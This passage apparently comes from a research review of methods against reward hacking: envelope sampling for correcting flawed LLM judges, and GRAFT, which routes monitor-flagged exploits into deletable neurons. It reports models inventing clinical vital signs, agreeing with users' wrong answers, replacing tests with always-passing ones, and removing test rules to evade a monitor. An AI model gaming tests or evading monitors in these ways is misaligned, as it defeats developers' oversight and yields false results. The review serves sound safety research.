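Ray trained no language models, so the experiments don't measure the effect on honest learning. Xiaomi came closest to a large-scale test when it used an agent to search its training environments for exploits before the MiMo runs. If a search finds more flaws than developers can fix, the multiplication experiments suggest that developers should first fix the ones that can be exploited on many tasks.

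### Choosing which outputs experts should label

Developers may have only a few expert labels to correct an LLM judge's mistakes. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) ask which outputs the experts should label in *How to post-train on a surrogate*. Samples from the reference policy are a poor choice when the judge overrates a rare behaviour, because the experts will probably never see it. Training can then make that behaviour common.

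Their method, envelope sampling, starts from the policy that would result from optimising the uncorrected judge, so the labels go to outputs that training is likely to reach. It also gives extra weight to outputs that are less common under this policy, since a corrected judge might favour those instead. One can do this by drawing outputs from the optimised policy and keeping each with a probability that depends on how common it is there.

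They prove the advantage in a simplified model with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. Suppose there are 100 bad outputs, which together make up 10⁻⁵ of the reference policy's output. Labelling about 1,400 samples from the envelope is enough to find all of them with 90% confidence. After labelling 8 million samples from the reference policy, enough bad outputs would typically remain unfound for strong optimisation to exploit. In this model, no sampling method needs substantially fewer labels than the envelope.

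In one experiment, researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so the model learned to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. They labelled eight notes and had another model rewrite the judge's rubric in response.

| Clinical notes | Notes with at least three invented vital signs | Quality score |
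|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| After training, labels from the reference policy | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| After training, labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the model improved by only 0.007 over its starting point. The "expert" was also a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, so the results don't show how physicians would rate the notes.

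The other experiment used trivia questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and the judge rewards agreement. A 27-billion-parameter model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Optimising the uncorrected judge with a KL coefficient of 0.25 would raise that to 37.7%. After 256 labels, the error rate was above 33% with samples from the reference policy and 2.1% with the envelope. The researchers calculated these rates from the probabilities of two answers and did not train the model.

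To use this method on an agent, developers first have to approximate the policy that optimises the flawed reward, which may take a complete training run that they then discard. If that run never discovers a particular exploit, the sample probably won't contain it. The theory also assumes that the judge is already fairly close to the true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on short texts, not long agentic tasks. Their method can remove a judge's flaw if the experts see it, whereas Rubric Dropout only makes the flaw harder to exploit reliably.

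### Training exploits into parameters that developers can delete

Developers can also use a monitor that recognises some exploits. They usually penalise the attempts it flags, which can teach the model to use exploits that the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAFT that leaves the reward unchanged.

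GRAFT adds two sets of new neurons to the model and freezes the original weights. Attempts that the monitor flags update only the first set, while all other attempts update both. After training, the developers delete the first set, which ideally removes the exploits. The monitor's flags affect which neurons an attempt updates, not how much reward it earns, so the model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. In separate "anchor" training, the developers also train the model with only the second set switched on, so that it still works after the deletion.

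The main experiment used the *Countdown-Code* puzzles and a model with 8 billion parameters. Earlier fine-tuning had given the model an exploit rate of 4.7%. The monitor recognised only one exploit, replacing the test with one that always passes. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, that exploit disappeared, but the model learned to remove a rule from the test instead. It did this in about 26% of attempts, and the monitor detected none of them.

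With GRAFT, the model used the recognised exploit in up to 38% of attempts during training. After the researchers deleted the extra neurons, the rate of every kind of exploit was close to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles legitimately than before training. When they trained with the extra neurons but ignored the monitor, about 22% of attempts were exploits after the deletion. Ward and colleagues think the unrecognised exploits never spread because the recognised one was already earning the reward, so finding others would have added little.

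The same explanation implies that a model that earns its reward through exploits also has little to gain from honest solutions. In some settings, the model produced only exploits during training, so it had no honest attempts to learn from. GRAFT can also store useful skills in the neurons that developers later delete. It often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty did, and without anchor training, performance fell almost to zero in two of six toy environments. GRAFT can also fail to remove unrecognised exploits if they have too little in common with the recognised ones.

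The largest test used a 32-billion-parameter model on coding tasks of up to 64 turns. The researchers trained it to imitate recorded attempts, half of which were exploits, and labelled only a fifth of the exploits. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest attempts each cheated about 30% of the time. The results were less clear without the instruction to cheat. Most methods had exploit rates below about 5%, and the version that ignored the monitor solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

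That experiment had one run per method. It also used no reinforcement learning, so the model could not discover new exploits as it trained. The reinforcement learning experiments covered only single-turn tasks, with simple programs as monitors. An agent that repairs software over hundreds of turns would be a harder test for GRAFT, especially on tasks where almost every passing attempt is an exploit.
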